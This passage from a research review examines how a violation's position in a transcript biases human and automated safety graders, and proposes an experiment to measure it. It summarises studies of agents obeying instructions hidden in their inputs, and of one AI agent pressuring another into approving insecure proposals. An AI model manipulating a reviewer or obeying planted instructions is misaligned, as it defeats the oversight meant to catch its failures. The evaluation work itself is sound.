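The original kappa understates how closely the readers agreed. In more than 85% of cases, either all three gave the same grade or two agreed and the third was one grade away. Kappa counts "satisfied" against "highly satisfied" as a full disagreement, and merging those two grades raised it to 0.12.

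The final figure, however, is inflated, because the purpose of the meeting was to reach agreement. Comparing the readers' scores with the users' is a better test, and revision brought them only slightly closer. Throughout the process, the readers' combined score exactly matched the user's own score in 31% to 38% of dialogues. Most of the gain in agreement came from readers moving towards one another.

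The first revision is arguably the most relevant to grading. The readers knew only that they disagreed, but rereading the dialogue brought their scores closer together. They had evidently missed or misjudged something the first time, although the study doesn't report whether it tended to be early or late in the dialogue.

When one reader disagreed with the other two, the group was more likely to move towards that reader if their score was lower than if it was higher. Chu and colleagues think the low scorer had often noticed a specific problem. In safety grading, this tendency would help a grader who had spotted an early violation persuade two colleagues who had missed it, whereas a majority vote would discard the finding.

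### Why a regression cannot establish bias

Even a clear upward trend in the coefficients would not prove that raters overweight the ending. One reason is that the same person often gives both kinds of score, and the mark for a later reply may already reflect what came before it. Suppose a conversation has two replies, of quality q₁ and q₂, and the rater gives them exactly equal weight, so the overall rating is R = q₁ + q₂. The mark for the first reply is simply m₁ = q₁. But a good first reply puts the rater in a generous mood, so the mark for the second is m₂ = q₂ + cq₁. Substituting the marks for the qualities gives

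R = (1 − c)m₁ + m₂

If c is 0.5, the regression gives weights of 0.5 for the first reply and 1 for the second, so a rater with no recency effect appears to have a strong one. If a good first reply raises expectations and makes the second look worse, c is negative. A value of −0.5 gives weights of 1.5 and 1, which looks like primacy. Effects like these do seem to occur, because *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* reports that people's satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that collecting both scores on one screen may have linked them.

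Neighbouring turns also tend to resemble each other, which makes it hard to separate their effects. If every pair of six marks correlates at 0.8, the margin of error on each coefficient is roughly double what it would be if the marks were unrelated. With fewer than 300 conversations, much of a rise in the coefficients from earlier to later turns could then be due to chance.

A different error arises when researchers treat every turn as a separate observation. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 202 conversations between people and language models, containing 11,639 pairs of turns. Of 81 links between measurements of individual turns and labels for manipulative behaviour that looked statistically significant, 34 (42%) disappeared after a correction for the dependence between turns. The correction partly relies on an effective sample size,

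n_eff = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where n is the number of turns and ρ is the correlation between each turn and the next. If ρ is 0.8, 200 turns carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that used turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no such correction. The conversations came from only five users, so the 42% may not apply elsewhere. Smith and colleagues largely avoid this problem because each conversation is one observation in their regression.

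Replies can also get better or worse as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports that human ratings of a language model's replies fell during a dialogue, while ratings of human-written replies rose slightly. If some conversations deteriorate and others don't, marks for late replies will vary more than marks for early ones. Suppose again that R = m₁ + m₂ and the two marks are uncorrelated, but the second has twice the standard deviation of the first. The first then correlates with the overall rating at 0.45 and the second at 0.89, even though the rater weights them equally. A finding that ratings correlate most with the last item, as in the search study, could therefore reflect greater variation in the last mark rather than greater weight on it. Regression coefficients avoid this problem if the marks are on the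 same scale.

Finally, conversations usually stop for a reason. Chu and colleagues modelled the chance that a user continues after turn t as

P(continue) = pₜ(1 − sₜ)

where pₜ is the chance that the user still has patience and sₜ is the chance that the user already has enough information. People leave because they are satisfied or because they have given up, so the last reply is often the one that settled the matter. It will predict the overall rating well even if the rater weights every reply fairly. Using the outside readers' turn scores, a model that included these decisions predicted users' preferences with about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for the simple unweighted model, and that difference was statistically significant. Safety tests that stop at the first violation create the same problem. Smith and colleagues' chats don't have it, because they all ended after six messages from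 each side.

### Conversations with newer assistants

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) provides the closest recent human data. Participants had about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, with a then state-of-the-art assistant. They rated their own satisfaction but didn't rate each reply. The researchers converted each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured, for example, how far the first response was from the user's request and how much the conversation shifted in meaning towards the end.

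Features from the beginning and end of the conversation were both related to satisfaction. Users tolerated a small mismatch in the first response, but satisfaction fell once the mismatch passed a certain size. Combinations mattered too, such as a promising start followed by a breakdown, or an early error from which the assistant recovered. A single set of position weights can't represent these patterns, because the effect of one reply depends on the others. Longer conversations got lower ratings, whereas in Chu and colleagues' study the satisfied users had the longer dialogues, so a conversation's continuing evidently means different things in different settings.

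*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gooding and Grefenstette for the claim that early turns have a disproportionate effect on how people perceive a conversation. The claim goes further than the cited analysis, which found effects at both ends of a conversation and did not compare the weights of individual turns. The paper's own benchmark doesn't clearly follow the claim either. In its main setting, the first two turns get 10% of the weight each and the remaining turns share the other 80% equally, so every turn counts the same in a ten-turn dialogue. In a five-turn dialogue, the last three turns get about 27% each, more than the first two.

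The benchmark covers 17 models and 3,400 dialogues. The ranking of the models stayed stable when the researchers varied the weight of each of the first two turns from 5% to 15%, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who compares models on average quality. But the result doesn't replicate the earlier findings about people, because language models produced the scores and the researchers chose the weights. It also provides little evidence for comparing a model that tends to fail early with one that tends to fail late.

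### Moving a failure within a session

*Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) reports an experiment that avoids most of the problems with regressions because the researchers decided where the failure would occur. Each of 257 people used a bank's chatbot for three tasks. They were randomly assigned to groups in which the chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none of them. Half the participants had more serious tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the rest had routine ones, such as scheduling a payment. Within each half, any failure was on the same task, and the researchers varied that task's place in the order. When the chatbot failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the user to rephrase it, and then gave up.

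After all three tasks, participants rated their overall trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7:

| Task on which the chatbot failed | Serious tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Trust was lower the later the failure came. Compared with no failure, a failure on the last task lowered trust about twice as much as the same failure on the first. Averaged over both kinds of task, trust was about 0.9 points lower when the failure came last than when it came first, a difference of more than three standard errors.

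Participants also rated their trust in the chatbot for each task right after finishing it. The failed task averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 in every group, wherever it came in the order. This is so close to the bottom of the scale that it leaves little room for an order effect, but it does show that people who met the failure early thought it was very bad at the time. When the next task went well, trust for that task returned to between 5.0 and 6.1, which Følstad and colleagues call a bounce-back effect. So people judged each task separately and still gave the failure less weight in the overall rating when it came early.

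The researchers offer two explanations. Participants may recall a recent failure more easily when they fill out the final questionnaire, or the successes that follow an early failure may repair their trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because moving the failure earlier always added successes after it. A pause with no tasks after the failure would have helped, since memory could fade without any further successes. The distinction matters for safety grading because rereading a transcript can remind graders of an early failure but doesn't stop later successes from repairing their trust.

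Trusting a chatbot less after a late failure may be reasonable. Everyone who saw a failure also saw two successes, so the totals were the same, but a user deciding whether to rely on the chatbot in future could sensibly treat its latest performance as the best guide. That reasoning doesn't apply to a grader using the any-violation rule, who is judging what has already happened. The failures were also harmless misunderstandings by a scripted chatbot, and the raters were its users, so the size of the effect may differ for people reading transcripts of dangerous behaviour.

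Earlier tasks still affected the ratings. People who saw a failure and then two successes rated their trust in the chatbot 0.8 or 0.9 points lower than people who saw no failure. That drop was about half as large as the one after a failure on the last task.

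## Safety labels from human graders and automated judges

To measure directly how a violation's position affects safety grading, researchers would need human verdicts on transcripts with known violation positions. Several recent studies collected human safety labels, and in one the researchers chose where to place every violation, but none reports how the verdicts varied with position. They do report how often people catch violations, how well graders agree, and how automated judges' verdicts change when a violation is moved.

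### One unsafe turn at every position

Ivry and Watanabe built the most suitable material. They started with 100 safe synthetic dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn to be unsafe but still fit the conversation. They repeated this for every turn, for eight categories of harm (such as harassment, deception and self-harm) and five levels of severity, which gave 24,000 unsafe dialogues. A speech generator then voiced each new turn to match the original speaker. The other turns stayed the same, so each unsafe dialogue differs from a safe one in a single turn, as the definition of position weight requires.

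The five human raters labelled 60 of the safe dialogues and 100 of the unsafe ones, 20 at each severity level. They did not know which dialogues or turns the researchers had altered.

| Intended severity | Ratings that said "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Safe dialogue | 15.3% |
| Level 1 (very mild) | 90% |
| Level 2 (mild) | 96% |
| Levels 3 to 5 (moderate to severe) | 100% at each level |

With 100 ratings at each level, the raters missed 10 violations at level 1, four at level 2 and none at higher levels. The instructions describe level 1 as a barely noticeable hint of negativity, so some of the level 1 misses may have been reasonable disagreements about whether the turn was unsafe. If the 60 safe dialogues are a fair substitute for the safe twins, the position weight averaged over all positions is 0.972 − 0.153, or about 0.82.

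Neither the paper nor its appendices split the human ratings by the position of the unsafe turn. A split would probably have been inconclusive, because there were only 14 misses. If the unsafe turns were spread evenly, about 18 of the 100 unsafe dialogues had theirs at the end. Even if position made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 14 misses fell in those 18 dialogues. So even the strongest possible evidence for a recency effect would have fallen just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

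There is more room for a recency effect in the severity ratings. When raters caught an unsafe dialogue, they rated it within one level of its intended severity 83.5% of the time, so their ratings were often a level off, and the violation's position could explain some of that error. But if a dialogue's average rating was typically off by about one level, comparing the 18 late violations with the 82 earlier ones could detect only a gap of half a level or more.

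The conditions also favoured careful reading. Raters worked in a quiet room and could take breaks, and Ivry and Watanabe acknowledge that people may rate differently when they know an experiment is about safety. Their results make it unlikely that careful graders often overlook a moderate or severe violation in a short conversation, wherever it appears, but provide much less evidence about mild violations.

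### Agreement about agent runs

Developers of safety tests for agents usually have people check a sample of the automated judge's labels. These checks use longer and more complicated transcripts, but the published results are mostly agreement figures.

The annotators in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had a description of the task, a short statement of the safety boundary and the full record of tool calls. They agreed on 128 of 160 four-turn runs, or 80%. If they labeled about half the runs unsafe, which is close to the benchmark's average, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6.

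Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) got much closer agreement in *LPS-BENCH*, which tests agents on long computer tasks. A run counts as safe only if every step meets the criterion written for that task. In one task, a user asks the agent to book show tickets for "the product leads" without saying who they are, and the agent fails if it books without asking, even if the booking goes through. Two annotators, who could not see the automated judge's labels, independently checked 216 runs and gave the same label to 210. Judging by the published safety rates of the three models that produced them, about a third of the runs were safe, which puts kappa above 0.9.

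*INFUSE* (2026) tests whether agents obey instructions an attacker has hidden in the material they read. Three annotators labelled 219 transcripts, and at least two of them labelled each one. They had to mark the agent as having complied if the hidden instruction changed what it did, even if it followed the instruction only partly or tried and failed. This criterion is close to the any-violation rule.

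| Study | Transcripts | Agreement between annotators | Automated judge's agreement with the annotators' shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 216 | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| *INFUSE* | 219 | kappa 0.85 | kappa 0.92 |

Agreement between graders is a poor test for recency effects, because graders who share a bias can still agree. Suppose two graders each miss a quarter of early violations. If they miss them independently, they disagree on 37.5% of the runs with early violations, and the evaluator will notice. If both miss the same quarter, perhaps because those violations looked harmless when they happened, they agree on every run. *INFUSE* makes this argument about automated judges, and it applies equally to human graders.

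The comparison with an automated judge narrows this gap a little. In the LPS-BENCH check, a violation that both annotators missed but the judge caught would appear as a mismatch between the judge and the shared human label. Only eight of the 210 runs had a mismatch, so at most 4% contained a violation of this kind. The comparison cannot reveal violations that the annotators and the judge all missed.

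Early violations are common enough for such misses to matter. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* found that the earliest unsafe act came in the agent's first two turns in 93 of them (55%). The study has human verdicts for one set of runs and the location of the violations for another, but does not report the two together.

But many early violations are still visible at the end. In one of the team's examples, a shopping assistant has to recommend low-cost headsets for a support team. Under pressure from the user, it makes an expensive brand its main recommendation in the first turn and does so again in the second. A grader who remembered only the last turn would still fail this run. Runs are most exposed to a recency effect when the agent does something unsafe early and then behaves well.

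Human checks also tend to cover the shorter runs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* allowed ten turns instead of four in 180 scenarios, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. For failures that build up over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. An automated judge produced these figures, and the human check covered only four-turn runs. If the judge's sensitivity to early or late violations changes with run length, part of the increase could come from the judge.

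In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators labelled each selected thought or action of an agent separately. They did not have to combine the steps into one verdict on the whole run, so a recency effect could not enter at that stage. Single steps were still sometimes ambiguous, and the team dropped eight samples, four because the scenario contained no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible.

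### Annotators who stopped counting

One check of human labels found that people ignored a late part of the transcript. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether one AI agent can get another to approve a proposal that it should reject. In most of the scenarios, the first agent submits a flawed proposal, such as insecure code, and the second reviews it. If the second agent rejects the proposal, the first can keep trying until the conversation reaches its limit of eight turns.

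The researchers then paid 247 people to check their automated scorer on 300 transcripts. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. One question was whether the first agent had "at any point" offered to change the proposal or made new commitments. Annotators confirmed only 38% of the scorer's positive labels on this question. In a sample of disagreements, the researchers found that annotators had stopped counting such offers once the reviewer rejected the proposal, while the scorer had counted offers made at any time.

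This is an early-stopping error. Its effect on position weights is the reverse of recency, because the annotators gave the late offers no weight. They stopped counting when the reviewer rejected the proposal, not at a fixed turn. If the reviewer had rejected it at turn 6 instead of turn 2, they would presumably have counted everything up to turn 6.

The researchers think the annotators saw a later concession as separate from a change to the proposal under review, and blame the wording of the question. The instructions may have encouraged this. They told annotators not to count offers that the first agent made after accepting a rejection, and annotators could easily have started ignoring offers slightly sooner, from the rejection itself. An annotator with perfect recall of the transcript could have made the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't mean that the annotators stopped reading.

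The evidence for this pattern is thin. It comes from the researchers' reading of 48 disagreements, which covered several questions and favoured cases where two annotators had both rejected the scorer's label. On this question, pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09, so their agreement was barely better than chance. They were also judging one behaviour rather than giving a safety verdict.

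Still, a safety grader could easily do something similar by treating an early refusal as the outcome of the test and disregarding later compliance. But stopping after a clear violation is harmless under the any-violation rule, because nothing later can change the verdict.

If some graders ignore what follows a refusal and others give the ending extra weight, the team's average position weights could look flat, and an evaluator could overlook both problems.

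### Conversations with 112 raters each

The DICES dataset contains unusually many human safety labels for each conversation. It includes 350 conversations in which people discussed sensitive topics with LaMDA, an older Google chatbot. A separate group of 112 people rated all 350 on five yes-or-no criteria, including harm, unfair bias and misinformation. Researchers usually count a rating as unsafe if any of the five criteria applies.

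Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used these ratings in *Annotation alignment* to compare people with language models. The median rater's labels correlated at 0.51 with the average of all 112 raters. The averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.95. A standard formula for the reliability of averages then implies that the labels of two individual raters correlate at only about 0.25.

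Most transcripts have only one or two graders, and with so much variation between individuals, a position effect is hard to see. With 112 raters, the share who call a conversation unsafe has a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect fairly small differences between conversations. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If all 112 people gave the last reply too much weight, the two halves of the group would still agree almost perfectly.

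Movva and colleagues studied demographic groups and language models, not the position of unsafe replies. A researcher could score each reply in their conversations separately and test whether late unsafe replies predict the share of unsafe ratings better than early ones do. This would be a useful first look and take little work, but it would have the same problems as the chatbot satisfaction studies, because nobody assigned the unsafe replies to their positions and the late ones may have been worse.

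The paper also shows that disagreement over what counts as safe can outweigh other influences on the labels. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most human raters had rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question, and the raters seem to have objected to its giving any advice on such questions. If chatbots tend to give advice late in a conversation, a researcher analyzing ratings by position could mistake this objection for a recency effect.

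### Scoring only the last reply

Some tests give all the weight to the last reply by design. In the formula for an overall score, the final exchange has a weight of 1 and every other exchange has a weight of 0. Graders may read the earlier exchanges for context but are told to score only the last one. This weighting comes from the protocol rather than from grader bias, so better training or more reading time would not change it.

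Morrin says that WeVal, a platform from The Collective Intelligence Project, largely rates final responses. In one WeVal test, the model plays a therapist, and the user mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. The criteria include whether the reply recognises a possible suicide risk and declines to provide the list.

Scoring one reply is reasonable in a test like this, because the model under test wrote only one. The same is true when an evaluator writes a long conversation in advance and asks the model for the next reply. Scoring one reply is a problem when the tested model wrote the whole conversation, or when people use the results to predict how it would behave over one.

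Suppose a model has a 3% chance of breaking the policy in each reply, independently of the others. A test that scores single replies would find a violation rate of 3%. Under the any-violation rule, which counts a conversation as a violation if any reply breaks the policy, the rate for 20-reply conversations would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Violations in real conversations are rarely independent, so the true rate could be well below 46%, or above it if the model becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on.

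Morrin argues that models often become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in them, and in a 40-turn test it published in October 2025, an August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer. An updated version was more stable. Morrin also cites research in which behaviours such as talk of a relationship with the user usually first appeared after the second turn and then became more frequent.

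Morrin proposes evaluating the whole dialogue rather than only the last reply, and reporting what happens turn by turn. Psychosis-bench, which Morrin describes as a step in this direction, uses 12-turn scenarios. An automated judge tracks how far the model confirms a delusion, how far it enables harm, and how often it offers a safety intervention. A turn-by-turn record lets evaluators apply any scoring rule afterwards and includes earlier violations that a record of only the last reply would omit.

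Morrin's article is an argument about test design and presents no new data on graders. It also accepts that checks at the end of a conversation are essential for acute hazards. A model that gives a suicidal user dangerous information has failed, however well the conversation went before that. The case against last-reply scoring is strongest for harms that build up slowly and for violations followed by good behaviour.

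### How automated judges respond to position

Automated judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers can show them the same violation at every position. Ivry and Watanabe did this with all 24,000 unsafe dialogues. Each judge gave a dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. For each level of severity, the researchers calculated how far the average score fell below the average for safe dialogues. They defined sensitivity as the smallest of the five drops, which is usually the drop for mild violations. Position bias is then

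PB = sensitivity with the violation in the last turn − sensitivity with the violation in the first turn

Suppose a hypothetical judge scores safe dialogues at 0.8. If the score falls to 0.4 when the violation comes last and to 0.6 when it comes first, the drops are 0.4 and 0.2, so PB is +0.2. A positive PB indicates recency, and a negative one indicates primacy. If scores below 0.5 counted as failures, the dialogue would fail only when the violation came last.

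To summarise each judge, Ivry and Watanabe took the absolute value of PB at each dialogue length and averaged the results. These are three of the figures, all for judges that had accurate transcripts:

| Judge | Input | Sensitivity | Average absolute position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Transcript only | 0.229 | 0.029 |

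The judges varied widely. In the two Qwen rows, the same model judged the same dialogues with almost the same overall sensitivity, but adding audio made its position bias about ten times as large. Position bias therefore depends partly on how an evaluator sets up the judge. An evaluator who picked the most sensitive judge would have chosen Llama, which also had the largest position bias.

The averages use absolute values, so a judge that favours late violations by 0.3 gets the same figure as one that favours early violations by 0.3. The paper plots the signed values against dialogue length, and its discussion suggests that long inputs combining text and audio can lead a judge to give recent turns more weight. But the text does not identify which judges showed recency and which showed primacy.

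Averaging absolute values also makes random error look like bias, since the average can't be zero unless every value is. Each comparison used only about a dozen original dialogues. Random error added no more than about 0.03 for the transcript-only Qwen judge, so it probably doesn't explain figures ten times as large, although other judges may give noisier scores. The judges in the table are also small by current standards, with roughly 8 billion parameters.

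Other experiments with language models have found bias in both directions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of scientific evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a series of ten and filled the other places with identical neutral material. In four of the tested configurations, the evidence changed the model's stated belief most when it came first, which is a primacy effect. The design is very similar to moving one violation among harmless exchanges.

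Positional bias can change with the length of the input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that once the input filled more than half of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), models were better at finding and using information closer to the end. A judge might therefore show one bias on a 20-turn chat and another on a run of several hundred actions.

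Automated judges are also susceptible to carry-over when an evaluator puts many items into one session. In an experiment from *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged a series that began with clearly acceptable items and ended with clearly unacceptable ones. The chance of a "no" rose from 7% at the third item to 100% by the fourteenth. Much of that rise was justified, because the later items were worse. When the researcher interleaved the two kinds, there was no significant drift. Starting a fresh session for each transcript would prevent this carry-over.

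### Why automated judges cannot replace human data

Cekinmez and colleagues give the best reason not to skip the human experiment and infer people's position weights from an automated judge's. They tested whether the timing of the question affects language models as it affects people. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, people showed significant recency only when they answered step by step. Cekinmez and colleagues found that many models departed from human behaviour, with biases that their paper's title calls opposite to those of humans.

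Automated judges usually receive the whole transcript and give one score, and human graders usually give one verdict at the end. Their biases evidently differ despite this similar timing, so their results aren't interchangeable.

Cekinmez and colleagues also found that position biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, so an evaluator who had compared one judge with human graders would need to repeat the comparison after every upgrade. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models choosing between options show some order effects that nobody has reported in people. That task differs from grading one transcript, but the finding is another sign that models and people don't have all the same biases.

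High agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't show that either is free of recency bias. For example, a set of 1,000 transcripts might include 100 with a violation in the last exchange, 100 with an earlier violation and 800 that are clean. Human graders catch 95 of the late violations and 75 of the early ones, while a judge with the opposite bias catches 75 late and 95 early. If both label every clean transcript correctly and their catches overlap as much as possible, they disagree on 40 transcripts. They therefore agree on 96%, about the same as in the LPS-BENCH check.

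Borrowing the judge's position weights could then do real damage. In the earlier example of two models that both violate the policy in 20% of transcripts, human graders recorded 19% for Model A, which fails only in the last exchange, and 15% for Model B, which fails only before it. Suppose an evaluator tries to correct these rates with the judge's catch rates of 75% for late violations and 95% for early ones:

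Model A: 19% / 0.75 = 25.3%
Model B: 15% / 0.95 = 15.8%

The correction widens a false gap between the two models from 4 percentage points to 9.5. If the catch rates had been measured on the human graders, the correction would have put both models at 20%.

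## An experiment that moves the unsafe exchange

An evaluation team can measure its graders' catch rates by placing one violation at different points in a transcript and recording how people grade each version. Ivry and Watanabe's benchmark is almost suitable for this, but GPT-4o rewrote the unsafe turn for each position, so the wording changed along with the position. The design below keeps the wording fixed and adds a second arm, in which an early violation stays in the same position and only the ending changes.

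### One violation, three positions

The team starts with 60 safe conversations of nine exchanges each, preferably ones that wander between topics. For each conversation, it writes a tenth exchange, in which the user makes a request and the model's reply breaks the policy. In a conversation about a tax return, for example, the user might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the model explains how. Nothing else in the conversation refers to this exchange, so the team can put it first, in the middle or last without changing the wording.

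Each version needs a matching safe version, in which the model refuses the same request at the same point. Without these safe versions, the team couldn't tell whether graders catch more violations at the end or are just more suspicious of odd requests there.

That makes six versions of every conversation. The team sorts them into six sets, each containing all 60 conversations once, with ten in each version, and randomly assigns each grader to one set. No grader sees two versions of the same conversation, because that could reveal what the experiment varies. All graders apply the any-violation rule and see their transcripts in shuffled order.

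The experiment can't show a difference if graders catch every violation at every position, and Ivry and Watanabe's raters caught everything from moderate severity upwards. Mild violations leave more room for a difference, but they have to be real violations. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), Subramanian, Islam and Khan had two people check conversations that an automated process had labelled unsafe. Both people confirmed the label 84.2% of the time when replacing a piece of the user's text had made the conversation clearly safer, but only 41.9% of the time when the label was based on language models' judgement alone. Policy experts with plenty of time should therefore agree on every violation before a grader sees it, and a pilot should show that graders catch most of them but not all.

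### One violation, four endings

In the second arm, the violation stays at exchange 3 of 10. A separate group of graders reads these transcripts, and only the model's last reply varies. To keep even the last request the same, the user could ask for a summary of the whole conversation. The model then does one of the following:

- summarises the tax advice and says nothing about the email account (neutral)
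- gives the same summary and apologises for having explained how to get into the account (apologetic)
- gives the same summary and firmly refuses to repeat those instructions (refusal)
- gives the same summary and repeats the instructions in full (second violation)

All four transcripts should fail under the any-violation rule. The fourth ending tests for dominance, which is whether the last exchange usually decides the verdict regardless of what came before.

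An apology may sway human graders. Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2010), in *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*, found that people judging someone's moral character give extra weight to behaviour at the end of that person's life, even when it contradicts a far longer stretch of earlier behaviour. The effect appeared only when the late change was intentional, apparently because people took it to reveal the person's "true self". A grader might likewise read a late apology as evidence of what the model is really like. The comparison is imperfect, because the study concerned moral character at the end of a life, while graders have to judge conduct in a transcript.

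A superficial apology can strongly sway automated judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology. The models should have called each pair a tie, but most preferred the apologetic version, one of them by a margin of nearly 100%, and one model clearly preferred the version without the apology. A friendly closing line offering more help made little difference to most of them. These were older models judging single replies, and the apology came at the start, so the result is a reason to include the apologetic ending but doesn't show how people will respond to it.

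### Missed or forgiven

Once their verdict is locked, graders should mark any exchange they think broke the policy, which helps separate violations they missed from ones they forgave. People can do this fairly consistently. Subramanian and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the user turns that were essential to an unsafe outcome. In 108 of the 117 conversations that both judged at least partly unsafe, they marked at least one of the same turns.

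A grader who expects the marking question will start searching for violations. One solution is to ask only for verdicts in the first two-thirds of the queue and add the marking question in the last third.

The grading software should also log which exchanges were on the screen, for how long, and whether the grader scrolled back. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used eye tracking for a similar purpose while students searched for a letter among similar shapes. Without any intervention, the students missed 32% of the targets. They had never looked at the target in 17.8% of all trials that contained one, so in roughly another 14% they looked straight at it and failed to identify it. Scrolling logs are cruder than eye tracking, since text can sit on a screen unread, but they allow a similar division:

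| Unsafe exchange on screen | Grader marks it | Likely reason for the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Too briefly to read | No | Skipped it |
| Long enough to read | No | Forgot it or did not recognise it |
| Long enough to read | Yes | Noticed it and forgave it |

A grader who marks a violation while looking back through the text might have only just found it, so the team can again use the log to check whether the grader returned to the exchange after giving the verdict. To split the middle row, the team can show the exchange by itself at the end of the study. A grader who now calls it a violation had probably forgotten or overlooked it, while one who still calls it safe disagrees with the experts about the policy.

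### The analysis

The verdict has two values, so the natural tool is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a fail. For transcripts with one violation, the model is

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁·middle + β₂·last + β₃·severity + β₄·length + grader + transcript

where P is the probability of a fail. The terms "middle" and "last" equal 1 when the violation stands at that position and 0 otherwise, so β₂ compares the last position with the first. If graders fail 80% of transcripts with the violation first and 95% with it last, the odds are 4 and 19. β₂ is then the logarithm of 19/4, or about 1.56. The team runs the same model on the safe twins to see whether position changes the false alarms.

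The grader term accounts for some graders being stricter than others. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating such effects as draws from a shared distribution, so that the estimate for a grader with few judgements also uses information from the other graders. The model should also let the effect of position vary between graders, because an average can hide a few people with a strong recency effect.

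The transcript term is there because several people grade the same text, so their verdicts are not independent evidence about position. As a check, the team can resample whole conversations, with all their verdicts, and see how much β₂ changes. Schessl used this kind of resampling. Of the findings that survived it, 57% held up on held-out data, compared with 30% of those that passed only the uncorrected test.

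The experiment could test two predictions from earlier research, that the position effect varies with the severity of the violation and with the length of the conversation. If recency matters mainly for mild violations, as the peak-end rule suggests for a strict grader, the effect of placing the violation last should shrink as severity rises. Testing the effect of length requires a second batch of longer conversations, say 40 exchanges each. Detecting a 15-point difference between two position effects takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a single 15-point position effect.

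### What each result would mean

These invented fail rates show how the two arms relate. The column for two violations assumes that graders catch each one independently and fail the transcript if they catch either.

| Result | Early violation only | Last violation only | Both | Change from removing the last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 90% | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| Extra weight | 80% | 95% | 99% | 19 points |
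| Dominance | 20% | 95% | 96% | 76 points |

Removing the last violation lowers the fail rate even in the top row, because graders have one chance to catch a violation instead of two. A drop alone is therefore not evidence of recency. Dominance requires a drop of more than 50 percentage points. Each grader sees only one version, so the team can't observe individual verdicts changing, but the drop is the minimum share of verdicts that the ending could have changed.

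If the fail rate is 80% with the neutral ending and 55% with the apologetic one, the ending's content matters as well as the violation's position. The marks help explain why. If graders mark the early violation equally often under both endings, they noticed it but were more willing to forgive it after an apology.

To show that position has no meaningful effect, the team has to decide beforehand how small a difference it would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough. *Skewed Score* describes a common convention of 0.18 either way on the log-odds scale. Near a 95% fail rate, this is less than one percentage point, and an interval that narrow would take about 5,000 judgements per position even if the estimated difference were exactly zero. A range of five percentage points either way is more practical.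 If position makes no difference, about 400 independent judgements per position give an 80% chance of showing that any effect lies within that range.

### How many judgements

Suppose the team wants to detect a difference between fail rates of 95% and 80%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of judgements needed at each position is

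n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fail rates and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.69 and the bottom to 0.0225, so n is just over 75, which rounds up to 76.

This calculation treats every judgement as independent, but verdicts from the same grader tend to be similar. If each grader gives m judgements per position and these correlate at ρ, the usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises n from 76 to 145. Fifteen graders would be enough, but with six sets the number of graders must be a multiple of six, so the team would recruit 18 and get 180 judgements per position. That is also enough to compare last with first and last with middle, which takes 175 judgements per position when the significance level is split between the two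 comparisons.

The correction is probably too conservative for this design. Every grader judges all three positions, so a grader's general strictness raises all three fail rates and largely cancels out of the comparison. Differences in how strongly position affects each grader would not cancel, and the size of those differences is unknown.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more judgements. Distinguishing 95% from 90% requires 435 judgements per position, or 827 with the same correction. A drop from 95% to 45% would be detectable with about a dozen independent judgements per version, so a small pilot could detect dominance long before the team could measure a modest recency effect.

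### Text that reads oddly

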